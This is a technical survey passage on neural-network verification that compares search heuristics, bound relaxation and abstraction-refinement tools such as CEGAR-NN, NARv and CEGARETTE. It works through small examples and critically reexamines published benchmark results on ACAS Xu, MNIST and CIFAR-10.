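Machine-learning engineers often shrink networks to save memory and computing time. Pruning deletes weights or neurons that seem to matter little, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Both can produce much smaller networks with nearly the same accuracy. But as Chau and colleagues point out, the two networks have no formal link, so verifying the small one does not help verify the original.

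A small example shows the danger. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.9).

If every test input is below 0.9, the second neuron is always off in testing and looks useless. After pruning, the network computes ReLU(x), which never exceeds 1, so a verifier can prove that y ≤ 1.1. That bound does not hold for the original network, which outputs 1.3 at x = 1.

Deleting the neuron would have been sound if we had accounted for its possible effect on the output. Over the allowed inputs, the neuron's value is between 0 and 0.1, so it contributes between 0 and 0.3. If we add this interval to the output's bias, as Ladner and Althoff do, the small network's output can reach 1.3, and the verifier no longer proves y ≤ 1.1.

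A pruned or distilled network can still help find violations. If an attack or a verifier finds an input that violates the property in the small network, running the original network on that input shows whether it also violates the property there.

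## How does abstraction differ from the search heuristics inside a verifier?

Abstraction produces a smaller network, which a verifier still has to search. During the search, heuristics choose which neuron to split next and which open case to examine. Both abstraction and search heuristics aim to reduce the work of verification. A poor heuristic wastes time, whereas a poor abstraction produces spurious counterexamples, and one built incorrectly can produce false proofs.

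### What a search heuristic does

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, show how much a single choice can matter. Their example has two inputs, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1:

n₁ = ReLU(2x₁),  n₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = n₂ − n₁.

The query is whether y can be −0.5 or lower. Suppose the verifier splits on n₁ first. If n₁ is off, then x₁ ≤ 0, so x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and n₂ is off too. That makes y = 0, so the verifier can close this case and search only the other. If it splits on n₂ first, it can't close either case, because both contain counterexamples: (0.3, 0.7) when n₂ is off and (1, 0) when it is on.

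The better neuron to split on first depends on the query as well as the network. Suppose the query is instead whether y can be 0.5 or higher, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic only shows that y is at most 1, so the verifier has to split. One split on n₂ is enough to settle this query. If n₂ is off, then y = −n₁ ≤ 0. If n₂ is on, then x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, so n₁ is also on and y = −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. If the verifier splits on n₁ first, it needs a second split, because the upper bound from interval arithmetic is still 1 when n₁ is on.

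Other heuristics choose which open case to examine next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) studies this choice. The order matters most when the answer is SAT, because the search ends as soon as the verifier finds a counterexample. When the answer is UNSAT, the verifier has to close every case whatever the order.

### How branching rules score neurons

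*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes a branching rule as essentially a scoring function that estimates how good the verifier's bound will be after each possible split. The most accurate rule would compute the bound for both halves of every possible split. With 300 unstable neurons, that takes 600 bound computations before the verifier makes one split, so practical rules use estimates.

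BaBSR, the rule that Bunel and colleagues introduced, estimates how much looseness each neuron adds to the output bound. Let x be the sum entering an unstable neuron, with x between l and u. To compute a bound quickly, the verifier lets the neuron's output rise as high as the straight line from 0 at x = l to u at x = u. The line lies above the real ReLU, and the gap is largest at x = 0, where it equals

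g = −u·l / (u − l).

A split removes this gap, because the neuron is exactly linear in each half. How much this helps depends on how strongly the neuron pushes the output towards a violation. BaBSR estimates this effect, λ, by working backwards through the network from the output. For a neuron with no bias, the score is g·max(0, λ). With a bias b, the score is

| max(0, λb) − u/(u − l)·λb − g·max(0, λ) |.

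The first two terms account for how the split changes the bias's contribution to the bound. The verifier splits the neuron with the highest score.

Three neurons without biases show how the range and the effect combine:

| Neuron | Range of x | Effect λ | Largest gap g | BaBSR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | −1 to 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| q | −0.1 to 10 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| r | −2 to 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

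BaBSR chooses p. Neuron q affects the output more, but it is almost always on, so its gap is small. Neuron r has the largest gap but has little effect on the output.

Marabou also offers a polarity rule, which chooses the neuron whose range is most evenly balanced around zero. Here it would choose r, because the rule doesn't depend on a neuron's effect on the output. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives max(u/l, l/u) as an example of a polarity score, but this formula is highest for the least balanced neuron, q. Using the smaller ratio instead would match the paper's description.

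BaBSR computes all its scores in a single backward pass, but it doesn't account for how a split changes the bounds on other neurons. Filtered smart branching (FSB), from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), tests the most promising splits before choosing one. It shortlists at most two neurons per layer, one by a variant of the BaBSR score and one by g·max(0, λ). It then computes bounds for both halves of each candidate split and chooses the split whose worse half has the best bound.

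For example, suppose the verifier has to show that y ≤ 10. Splitting one candidate gives upper bounds of 10.1 and 14, and splitting another gives 11 and 12. FSB chooses the second because its worse bound is 12 rather than 14, even though the first almost proves the property in one of its cases. In a network with six hidden layers, FSB tests at most 12 candidates, which takes 24 bound computations instead of 600. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs bound propagation on graphics processors, uses a variant called k-FSB by default, which tests the k neurons with the highest BaBSR scores. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that a small k makes each step take much less computation and the splits slightly worse.

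### What better rules have gained

Davis and colleagues extend FSB by simulating two levels of splits instead of one. This takes longer, so they do it only near the top of the search, where a bad split affects the most cases, and then return to the verifier's usual rule. In Marabou, they score a simulated split by the number of neurons whose state it settles. If it settles a neurons in one half and b in the other, the score is

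a·b / (a + b + 1).

A split that settles five neurons in each half scores about 2.3, while one that settles nine in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8. The formula scores balanced splits higher because a lopsided split leaves one half almost as hard as before.

Lookahead gave the largest gain on 235 queries defined by patterns of neuron activation. With a limit of 30 minutes per query, Marabou solved 30 of them with BaBSR and 47 when Davis and colleagues added lookahead. The gain depended on the settings, and several other configurations solved only 36. On MNIST networks with two layers of 256 neurons, lookahead made almost no difference. Marabou solved 369 queries with it and 370 without it.

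On six image classifiers in α,β-CROWN, lookahead cut the average time for UNSAT queries that needed branch and bound by between 8% and 22% compared with FSB, and it solved two more queries in total. These percentages are calculated from the reported average times. The separately reported speed-ups range from 15% to 24% and don't match those averages row by row. Lookahead can also slow the verifier down. With it, Marabou took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22 on one easy query, but 66 seconds instead of 538 on a hard one.

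Swisa and Katz trained a neural network to choose the splits. It receives each neuron's bounds and its scores under existing rules, and facts about the search so far, such as its depth. They first trained the network to imitate the existing rules, then penalized it for large searches. If k neurons are unsettled before a split, the search below that point could need up to 2^k − 1 splits. The penalty is the fraction of these that the verifier makes. With 10 unsettled neurons and 50 splits, for example, the penalty is 50/1,023, or about 0.05.

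They tested the learned rule on 170 ACAS Xu queries with a one-hour limit. Marabou timed out on 23 queries with the learned rule, 25 with BaBSR, 27 with polarity and 63 with pseudo-impact. Pseudo-impact, which favours neurons whose earlier splits had the most effect, was also used for the first three splits in all four runs. The gain over BaBSR is small and required about two hours of training on queries from the same benchmark. The method is therefore best suited to verifying many related properties of one network.

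Despite its poor result elsewhere, pseudo-impact solved more queries than BaBSR on the MNIST networks with two layers of 256 neurons. Davis and colleagues found that it solved 405, while BaBSR solved 370. The best rule depends on the network and the property, and is hard to know in advance.

### Why a heuristic cannot change the answer

On every allowed input, the sum entering a neuron is either at most 0 or at least 0, so the two halves of a split together cover all the inputs. As *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes, the original query is SAT if and only if at least one of the sub-problems is SAT. This holds whichever neuron the verifier splits, so every rule for choosing neurons leads to the same answer, given enough time. Swisa and Katz could therefore let an unverified neural network choose the splits without risking a false proof.

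Abstraction replaces N in the query ⟨N, P, Q⟩ and leaves P and Q unchanged, so the new query can have a different answer. If the abstraction is too coarse, the answer can change from UNSAT to SAT, and the counterexample is spurious. If the construction is wrong, the answer can change from SAT to UNSAT, which is a false proof, as in the earlier example of a merge with negative inputs.

The two techniques also affect the number of cases differently. A network with 20 unstable neurons has up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of on/off states. With a good heuristic, the verifier may finish after examining very few of them. For instance, if splitting two neurons is enough to settle the other 18, it examines at most four cases. But the heuristic doesn't lower the maximum, and a hard query may come close to it.

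An abstract network with 10 unstable neurons has at most 1,024 combinations, whichever heuristic the verifier uses. But the verifier may examine all 1,024 and return a spurious counterexample, which doesn't show whether the property holds for the original network. If each refinement adds one unstable neuron and the proof succeeds at 15, the limit for all six rounds is 64,512 combinations, about 6% of the original network's limit. If refinement continues to 20, the total limit is 2,096,128, about twice the limit without abstraction.

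Abstraction reduces the number of neurons, but not always the number of unstable ones. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and two inc neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1). Both always output 0. Merging them takes the larger of each pair of weights and gives ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is unstable. A verifier would do better to delete both neurons.

### Bound relaxation keeps the network at full size

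Bound relaxation, which provides the bounds in branch and bound, is easy to confuse with both heuristics and abstraction. Like the abstract interpretation described earlier, a relaxation over-approximates the values that neurons can take and leaves all the neurons in place. Elboher and colleagues distinguish their method from AI2, a 2018 verifier based on abstract interpretation, because AI2 over-approximates the input property and the regions the computation can reach, not the network itself. DeepPoly, the verifier in Ashok and colleagues' experiments, also uses relaxation, bounding each ReLU's output with linear constraints, as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes.

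A small network shows how the three techniques handle the same query. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y = h₁ + h₂.

The output is the distance between x₁ and x₂, so it never exceeds 1. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic allows h₁ and h₂ to reach 1 at the same time, so it gives only y ≤ 2.

- **Splitting:** If h₁ is on, then x₁ ≥ x₂, so h₂ is off and y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. If h₁ is off, then y = h₂ ≤ 1. The verifier proves the property in two cases. Splitting on h₂ works equally well, so the choice of heuristic doesn't matter here.
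- **Linear relaxation:** The straight-line upper bounds are h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Their sum is exactly 1, because the inputs cancel. This proves the property without a split.
- **Abstraction:** Both neurons are pos and inc, so we can merge them, which gives ȳ = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The merged neuron is never off, so there is nothing to split. But the merged network outputs 4 at (1, 1), where the original outputs 0, so the counterexample is spurious.

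This example is a bad case for merging because the two neurons have opposite incoming weights. A sensible merging rule would choose a better pair if one were available.

The example also shows why the remedies differ. The relaxation also permits impossible values, such as h₁ = h₂ = ½ at (0, 0), where both are 0. When this looseness prevents a proof, the verifier can split a neuron. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* points out that the verifier then no longer needs to over-approximate that neuron in either half. Once it has split every unstable neuron, the relaxation is exact. Splitting can't correct the merged network, because its error is in the weights, so the only remedy is to change the network by undoing the merge.

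| | Search heuristic | Bound relaxation | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The order of the search | The values each neuron may take | The network |
| Number of neurons | Unchanged | Unchanged | Usually smaller |
| Result of a poor choice | More cases | Loose bounds, so more cases | Spurious counterexamples |
| Remedy | A different split | More splits or tighter bounds | Refinement |
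| Can a wrong construction cause a false proof? | No | Yes | Yes |

Verifiers often combine these techniques. Ladner and Althoff's method even uses bound propagation to build its abstraction.

The word "abstraction" doesn't reliably show which technique a tool uses. In the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected for the 2025 verification competition, the nnenum team says its tool uses "multiple levels of abstraction", the NeuralSAT team describes an abstraction-based solver, and PyRAT's developers say theirs is based on abstract interpretation. None of these descriptions mentions replacing the network with a smaller one. The nnenum team, for instance, describes different ways of representing sets of neuron values.

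### Where the distinction blurs

An abstraction tool also needs heuristics to choose which neurons to merge and which merges to undo. Any choice that follows the merging rules keeps the result sound, so Elboher and colleagues suggest comparing only some pairs of neurons when comparing every pair takes too long.

Unlike a bad split, a bad merge changes the query and can cause a spurious counterexample. The refinement loop eventually undoes bad merges, so a poor merging heuristic, like a poor branching rule, only makes the whole run slower. But in their paper on residual reasoning, Elboher and colleagues warn that with poor heuristics, the whole sequence of abstract queries can take longer than the original query.

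Some branching rules also blur the distinction, because they produce new facts about the network. When Davis and colleagues simulate a split, they compute bounds on all the other neurons in both halves. If another neuron is on in both halves, it must be on everywhere in the current case. For example, if we add a neuron v = ReLU(1.5 − h₁ − h₂) to the example above, interval arithmetic puts the sum entering v between −0.5 and 1.5, so v appears unstable. The verifier then simulates a split on h₁. If h₁ is on, then h₂ is 0 and the sum is at least 0.5. If h₁ is off, the sum is 1.5 − h₂, which is also at least 0.5. The verifier can therefore fix v to on, even if it then decides to split a different neuron.

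This step does more than order the search, because each neuron that the verifier settles halves the maximum number of cases. A mistake here could cause a false proof, so the step needs its own soundness argument. Davis and colleagues prove a theorem for it and use it in Marabou. When they turned it off, the average time on one benchmark rose from 115 to 148 seconds, but the number of solved queries stayed the same. On another benchmark, it made no real difference.

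They did not use this step in α,β-CROWN because they consider it unsound there. They explain that the verifier's bounds on a neuron can become looser after a split. But this seems to show only that the step may not help. If the lower bound in each half is valid, the smaller of the two is valid for both halves together. If that bound is worse than the one the verifier already had, the verifier could keep the earlier one.

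### Does abstraction work with any verifier?

Elboher and colleagues describe abstraction as orthogonal to existing verification techniques, meaning that it can be combined with them. This is largely true of the basic refinement loop, because the abstract network is an ordinary ReLU network and the verifier can use any branching rule or relaxation. In their experiments, they used Marabou without modifying it.

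Elboher and colleagues note that an incomplete verifier might be faster but could make the whole method incomplete. It may leave an abstract query undecided and return no counterexample to guide the next refinement. It may also fail to decide the query on the fully refined network, which can't be refined further.

Some variants depend more closely on the verifier. As described earlier, residual reasoning needs a modified verifier, and interval biases need a special encoding.

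Abstraction can affect the verifier's speed because it changes the network that the heuristics and bounds work on. For example, the preparation for merging can turn one neuron into four copies with identical incoming weights. The copies always have the same state, so only two combinations are possible. But after a verifier that uses only interval bounds splits one copy, it may still treat the other three as unstable, which gives up to 16 combinations. A verifier that keeps the linear condition from the first split can rule out the other 14.

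Merging can also reduce the benefit of a good relaxation. In the three-way example, the linear bounds proved the property because h₁ and h₂ depend on the inputs in opposite ways, and merging removed that relationship. A verifier with only interval bounds would have lost nothing, because it couldn't use the relationship anyway. The time abstraction saves with one verifier is therefore weak evidence of how much it would save with another. The claim of orthogonality is justified for compatibility and soundness, but not for performance.

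### Proving that the abstraction is sound

Verifiers sometimes have bugs, so an UNSAT answer can be wrong. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample. To make UNSAT answers checkable too, some verifiers produce a formal proof that a separate program can examine. Marabou's proofs are trees that branch at every split, so they can be very large. A proof for 10 unstable neurons could have up to 1,024 leaves, and one for 20 could have up to 1,048,576.

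Abstraction could therefore make proofs much smaller, but a proof about the abstract network doesn't cover the original. In their 2025 work on proof production, Elboher and colleagues propose combining two proofs:

1. The query ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩ on the abstract network is UNSAT.
2. If ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩ is UNSAT, then ⟨N, P, Q⟩ is UNSAT too.

Together, the two proofs show that the property holds for the original network. A verifier such as Marabou can already produce the first, so the paper's main contribution is a method for producing the second.

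Their procedure uses the ordinary refinement loop until the verifier returns UNSAT, and only then produces the proofs. If it can't produce one of them, it refines the network and tries again. The early rounds can use any fast verifier, including one that doesn't produce proofs. But the tool has to solve the final abstract query a second time, with proof production turned on.

The second proof follows the construction of the abstract network one layer at a time. Elboher and colleagues work it out for Ladner and Althoff's method with interval biases. The proof starts with a network N₀ that is identical to the original except that each bias is written as an interval containing a single number. It then has one step for each layer in which the tool deleted neurons. To check a step, the proof checker confirms that:

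- the remaining weights and biases are the original ones, with only the entries for the deleted neurons removed;
- the interval added to the next layer's biases equals the deleted neurons' ranges multiplied by their outgoing weights.

The ranges must be correct too, which the checker can confirm by repeating the interval bound propagation. Each step then shows that the new network's possible outputs include all those of the network before it. Because these networks have interval biases, each produces a set of outputs for a given input, and for every x that P allows,

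N(x) ∈ N₀(x) ⊆ N₁(x) ⊆ … ⊆ N̄(x).

If no output in N̄(x) satisfies Q, then N(x) can't satisfy Q either.

The checker needs only the original query and the abstract network, because it can reconstruct the networks in between. It doesn't choose which neurons to delete, so nobody has to trust the heuristics that did. It can also use exact arithmetic, which would be too slow for the verifier's search but is practical here. The second proof needs only one pass through the layers, so it should be far smaller than a tree of splits.

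The checker also has to confirm that both proofs concern the same abstract network. In the numerical slip described in the previous section, the proof of over-approximation uses the correct bias interval, but the query written for Marabou uses a different one. Marabou could correctly prove that this query is UNSAT. Both proofs would be valid, but together they would prove nothing about the original network.

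Elboher and colleagues call this a work in progress. They expect the method to produce smaller proofs but have not yet implemented it. They also assume that P gives each input a separate range, though they say the approach can be generalised.

The detailed rules cover only the method with interval biases. The framework can accept other abstractions, but each needs its own proof rule. A rule for the merge that takes the maximum and the sum of the weights would have to check the neurons' labels and the new weights, and confirm that the values entering the merged neurons are never negative. The published lemmas for that merge omit the last condition, so a checker based on them would accept the false proof in the earlier example with negative inputs.

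## How much time has merging and refining saved in experiments?

Abstraction saves time only if building, verifying and refining the small networks takes less time in total than verifying the original network once. Developers tested this for several tools between 2020 and 2022, mostly on ACAS Xu, and the results vary widely. On one set of queries, the abstraction tool was typically hundreds of times faster than the plain verifier but solved fewer queries.

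### The 2020 comparison with plain Marabou

Elboher and colleagues compared CEGAR-NN with plain Marabou, which works directly on the original network. CEGAR-NN started from fully merged networks and used Marabou to verify them. Each run could take up to 20 hours.

One set of 90 queries checked two safety properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Another 900 queries tested robustness around 20 inputs per network, with ε = 0.1. The robustness queries used inputs where the best advisory was far ahead of the second-best, and checked only whether the second-best could overtake it, so UNSAT was expected for small ε. A full robustness check would also have to rule out the other three advisories.

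| | Safety properties | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by CEGAR-NN | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by plain Marabou | 35 | 893 |
| Median time, CEGAR-NN | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time, plain Marabou | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of CEGAR-NN's final network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The medians cover only the queries that both tools solved. The original networks have 310 neurons, counting inputs and outputs.

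On the safety properties, CEGAR-NN solved 23 more queries than Marabou and cut the median time from 17.7 hours to 17 minutes. But half of the queries in that comparison took Marabou between 17.7 hours and the 20-hour limit, so a somewhat longer limit might have let it solve many more than 35. Marabou was also slow here by the standards of the time. In 2017, the older Reluplex averaged under three hours per completed proof on a similar property, though on different hardware.

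Marabou solved all 805 robustness queries that CEGAR-NN solved, plus 88 more. Abstraction made many easy queries faster to solve but didn't help solve any new ones.

### How a larger network can be easier to verify

The average of 385 neurons for the safety properties is surprising because it is 24% more than in the original networks, yet CEGAR-NN was still far faster. Elboher and colleagues had argued that even a 13% reduction is highly beneficial, since verification becomes exponentially harder as networks grow. They had measured such a reduction, to an average of 268.8 neurons, in the experiment that compared full merging with stopping early.

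They suggest that these networks were easier because many of the original neurons were still merged. A network of 385 neurons is only about a third of the size that the preparation step can produce before merging. Many of the neurons that refinement restores may also be copies of one another, which are always on or off together. In the most favourable case, 350 restored neurons could be four copies each of about 88 originals. If the verifier recognises the copies, it would then have far fewer independent on/off choices than in a network with 300 distinct hidden neurons.

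The average size can also conceal large differences between queries. If half the queries ended on networks of 30 neurons and half on networks of 740, the average would be 385, and the small networks would account for the speed. The number of unstable neurons in each final network would be a much better measure of how hard it was to verify, but Elboher and colleagues report only the total number of neurons.

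### What the medians leave out

The median runtime over queries that both tools solved leaves out every query on which either tool failed. Suppose tool A solves two queries in 1 second each and times out on a third after two hours, while tool B solves all three in 10 seconds each. The median is 1 second for A and 10 seconds for B, even though A ran for more than two hours in total and B finished in 30 seconds.

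Similarly, in the robustness experiment, CEGAR-NN left 95 queries unsolved and Marabou left seven. If all of these ran to the 20-hour limit, they took 1,900 hours and 140 hours respectively. On the 805 queries that both solved, a saving of 15 seconds each would total about 3.4 hours. The true saving may be much larger, because a few slow queries can raise a total without affecting the median. Still, the reported 99% improvement describes a typical solved query and doesn't show that CEGAR-NN would finish the whole set sooner.

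The times also count only the work done inside Marabou. Elboher and colleagues found that choosing which neurons to merge took negligible time compared with verification, which is plausible when verification takes minutes or hours. But when verification takes 0.026 seconds, preparing and merging a network in Python could easily take longer, and the total time might be much closer to that of Marabou alone.

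### NARv with two verifiers

Liu and colleagues tested NARv in 2022 with two verifiers, Marabou and Planet. Planet is an older tool that is also sound and complete. The researchers ran each verifier on robustness queries with and without abstraction, under a 10-hour limit. One network, for MNIST, had two layers of 256 neurons. The other had six layers of 100 neurons and classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

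The table gives the average time in seconds, with the number of solved queries in brackets. There were 25 queries at each ε for MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

| Network and ε | Marabou | NARv with Marabou | Planet | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 60 (25) | 100 (25) | 366 (25) | 119 (25) |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 7,085 (22) | 972 (25) | 1,182 (25) | 260 (25) |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 17,063 (15) | 2,458 (25) | 1,143 (25) | 454 (25) |
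| MNIST, 0.05 | 28,465 (7) | 8,057 (20) | 1,276 (25) | 586 (25) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 8,824 (12) | 1,582 (12) | 34,642 (1) | 12,682 (8) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 28,516 (4) | 12,545 (8) | 36,000 (0) | 19,097 (7) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 36,000 (0) | 15,242 (7) | 36,000 (0) | 15,250 (3) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 36,000 (0) | 15,201 (7) | 36,000 (0) | 21,187 (3) |

This is stronger evidence than the 2020 medians because the averages include the failures and NARv never solved fewer queries than the verifier alone. The largest savings, 86.3% with Marabou and 78.0% with Planet, were both on MNIST at ε = 0.03. At ε = 0.02, where Marabou needed only a minute, NARv took 65% longer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that abstraction may not help with very easy queries.

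The averages count an unsolved query as 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds, so they understate the time the slower tool would need. They can also hide differences between queries. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.003, NARv with Marabou solved seven queries and failed to solve five within 10 hours. The five failures account for 180,000 of the roughly 182,900 seconds it used, which leaves an average of about seven minutes for each solved query.

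Two of the average times for NARv with Planet are inconsistent with the number of queries it solved. At both ε = 0.003 and ε = 0.004, it left nine of the 12 queries unsolved. If each unsolved query had counted as 36,000 seconds, the average would be at least 27,000 seconds, but the reported averages are 15,250 and 21,187. Some runs may have stopped early without an answer, or one of the published numbers may be wrong.

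The choice of verifier also strongly affected the MNIST results. At ε = 0.05, plain Planet solved all 25 queries in an average of 21 minutes. NARv with Marabou solved 20 and averaged more than two hours. Switching from Marabou to Planet therefore saved more time than adding abstraction to Marabou. On CIFAR-10, Planet was the weaker verifier, with or without NARv.

### NARv against the 2020 tool

Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with CEGAR-NN on ACAS Xu, using Marabou in both. They ran 900 robustness queries at each ε, with a one-hour limit. The table shows CEGAR-NN's results when it stopped merging early, which was its better setting here.

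| ε | Solved: NARv | Solved: CEGAR-NN | Average time: NARv | Average time: CEGAR-NN | Final hidden neurons: NARv | Final hidden neurons: CEGAR-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 50 s | 629 s | 271 | 860 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 88 s | 1,185 s | 210 | 882 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 105 s | 2,331 s | 212 | 887 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 169 s | 2,742 s | 229 | 884 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the difference as "11.6–26.6 times faster". Both figures come from ε = 0.01, the lower for stopping early and the higher for full merging. Liu and colleagues subtracted NARv's average time from CEGAR-NN's before dividing by NARv's, so the ordinary ratios are 12.6 and 27.6. At larger ε, CEGAR-NN often reached the one-hour limit, so the ratios there would probably be higher if both tools had run to completion.

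CEGAR-NN's final networks had more than twice the original 300 hidden neurons, averaging 684 to 828 even with full merging. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the preparation step, which enlarges the network more than NARv's does. NARv's final networks were only 10% to 30% smaller than the originals, so much of its advantage over CEGAR-NN came from not making the network larger.

These sizes are hard to reconcile with the average of 104.4 neurons that Elboher and colleagues measured on robustness queries in 2020. Their ε of 0.1 was larger than any in this test, which should normally make a query harder and require more refinement. The difference may be due to their choice of inputs where the best advisory had a wide lead.

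This experiment has no results for plain Marabou, so it doesn't show whether NARv saves any time on ACAS Xu. In the 2020 test, Marabou solved 893 of 900 robustness queries, with a median time of 15 seconds on those that CEGAR-NN also solved. NARv's average times were 50 to 169 seconds. Plain Marabou might have been faster, but these times can't settle that because they come from different queries and machines, and a few slow queries usually raise an average above the median.

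### CEGARETTE and the role of bound propagation

Cohen and colleagues tested CEGARETTE, which raises the threshold along with the output, against CEGAR-NN on ACAS Xu and three MNIST networks. The MNIST networks had 144 neurons in five layers, 320 in six and 224 in 15. The time limit was two hours for ACAS Xu and three days for MNIST. Before running each MNIST query, they tried 10,000 random inputs and discarded the query if the network misclassified any of them, which removed queries with easily found counterexamples.

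| Networks | Finished: CEGAR-NN | Finished: CEGARETTE | CEGAR-NN faster | CEGARETTE faster | CEGAR-NN refined less | CEGARETTE refined less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 397 | 851 | 272 | 115 | 73 | 2 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 396 | 576 | 127 | 252 | 1 | 283 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 230 | 718 | 83 | 134 | 0 | 133 |
| MNIST, 15 layers | 595 | 529 | 195 | 263 | 6 | 51 |
| Total | 1,618 | 2,674 | 677 | 764 | 80 | 469 |

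The last four columns count only shared queries, meaning those that both tools finished. CEGARETTE finished 65% more queries overall, but the tool that finished more queries was sometimes slower on the shared ones. On ACAS Xu, CEGARETTE finished more than twice as many queries as CEGAR-NN, but CEGAR-NN was usually faster on the shared queries. On the 15-layer network, CEGARETTE finished 66 fewer queries but was faster more often on the shared ones. Cohen and colleagues note that small changes to a query can send a solver down a very different search path, and give this network as an example.

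The CEGARETTE paper attributes the overall gain to fewer spurious counterexamples. The MNIST refinement counts fit this explanation, but the ACAS Xu counts don't, because among the queries both tools finished, CEGARETTE needed fewer refinements on only two and CEGAR-NN needed fewer on 73.

Much of the gain may instead come from bound propagation, because the earlier calculation showed that raising the threshold leads to a proof only if the bounds have already proved the property. The published algorithm has no other systematic way to finish more queries, although a different counterexample may happen to lead to a better refinement.

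Bound propagation has more trouble explaining the number of queries finished over time. The two tools finished similar numbers at short time limits, and CEGARETTE finished more only at longer ones. If bound propagation had settled the extra queries immediately, the lead should have appeared early. CEGARETTE may still refine the network several times after the bound has proved the property, because it doesn't compare that bound with the original threshold. These refinements could explain the delay, but the published results don't show whether they do.

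A run of plain Marabou would have helped here, because Marabou also propagates bounds through the original network. Cohen and colleagues used only CEGAR-NN as a baseline, reasoning that earlier work had already shown that abstraction often improves on direct verification. But in the 2020 experiment, plain Marabou solved more ACAS Xu robustness queries than CEGAR-NN did.

Some of the published counts are also inconsistent. The results table implies 664, 946 and 696 queries for the three MNIST networks, while the text gives 653, 797 and 560. CEGAR-NN's timeouts add up to 1,586, but the table gives 1,506. The totals of finished queries add up correctly.

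### Residual reasoning and CLEVEREST

The measured gains from reusing earlier search results are smaller. In their 2022 paper on residual reasoning, Elboher and colleagues ran 900 robustness and 180 safety queries on ACAS Xu with a two-hour limit. Residual reasoning timed out on 102 queries, compared with 125 for CEGAR-NN. It solved 28 queries that CEGAR-NN did not and failed to solve five that CEGAR-NN did. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119. On most of the others, the two finished within five seconds of each other, which counted as a tie.

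The search trees were small. Residual reasoning visited an average of 5.6 states per query, and CEGAR-NN visited 7.2. This saving of 1.6 states per query may help explain why the effect on solved queries was modest.

The attacks Zhao and colleagues added in CLEVEREST brought a larger relative gain. The tool solved about 50% more safety queries than CEGAR-NN and took 42% less time on average on the queries both solved. Both papers used CEGAR-NN as the baseline, so their results measure improvements to abstraction, not the time saved over direct verification.

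### One tool with very different scores

CEGAR-NN served as the baseline in several of these experiments, and its own results varied more than many of the reported improvements:

| Experiment | Time limit | ACAS Xu robustness queries solved by CEGAR-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues, 2020 | 20 hours | 805 of 900 |
| Elboher and colleagues, residual reasoning, 2022 | 2 hours | 784 of 900 |
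| Cohen and colleagues, 2022 | 2 hours | 397 of about 900 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022, full merging | 1 hour | 233 to 884 of 900, depending on ε |

The shorter time limit can explain only a small part of the fall from 805 to 397. CEGAR-NN solved 784 queries in the residual reasoning experiment, which had the same two-hour limit and used the same model of processor as the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues also took their 20 ACAS Xu robustness properties from the 2020 work and their code for merging and splitting from the residual reasoning release.

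Something else must account for most of the difference, but no explanation has been confirmed. The two experiments may have used different versions of Marabou or different settings for CEGAR-NN. They may also have encoded robustness differently, since a query about every other advisory is harder than one about only the second-best.

CEGARETTE's apparent gain on ACAS Xu depends heavily on which baseline result is used. It finished 851 queries, which is 454 more than CEGAR-NN's 397 in the same paper but only 67 more than the 784 in the residual reasoning experiment. If the two experiments used the same queries, most of the reported gain came from an unusually weak run of the baseline, but if CEGARETTE's queries were harder, 454 may be the fair figure.

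### What a fair comparison would need

A better experiment would run at least four tools on the same queries, with the same machine, time limit and verifier version. The first would be the plain verifier, and the second would try bound propagation on the original network before calling the verifier. The other two would be the older and newer abstraction tools, both starting with the same bound propagation step. Comparing the first two tools would show how much the bounds contribute, and comparing the second with the abstraction tools would show whether shrinking the network saves any further time.

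ARVerifier, the newer tool from *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, keeps NARv's merging rule but changes how it selects neurons. To measure the effect of that change, one would likewise have to run the tool with the old selection rule and leave everything else the same.

The times should cover the whole process, including building the abstract networks, and the results should include every failure. A curve of solved queries against time would show these results better than a median. SAT and UNSAT answers need separate counts because a tool can find a counterexample early by luck, while a proof has to cover every case. Repeated runs with small changes, such as a different order of neurons, would show how much of a difference is due to chance.

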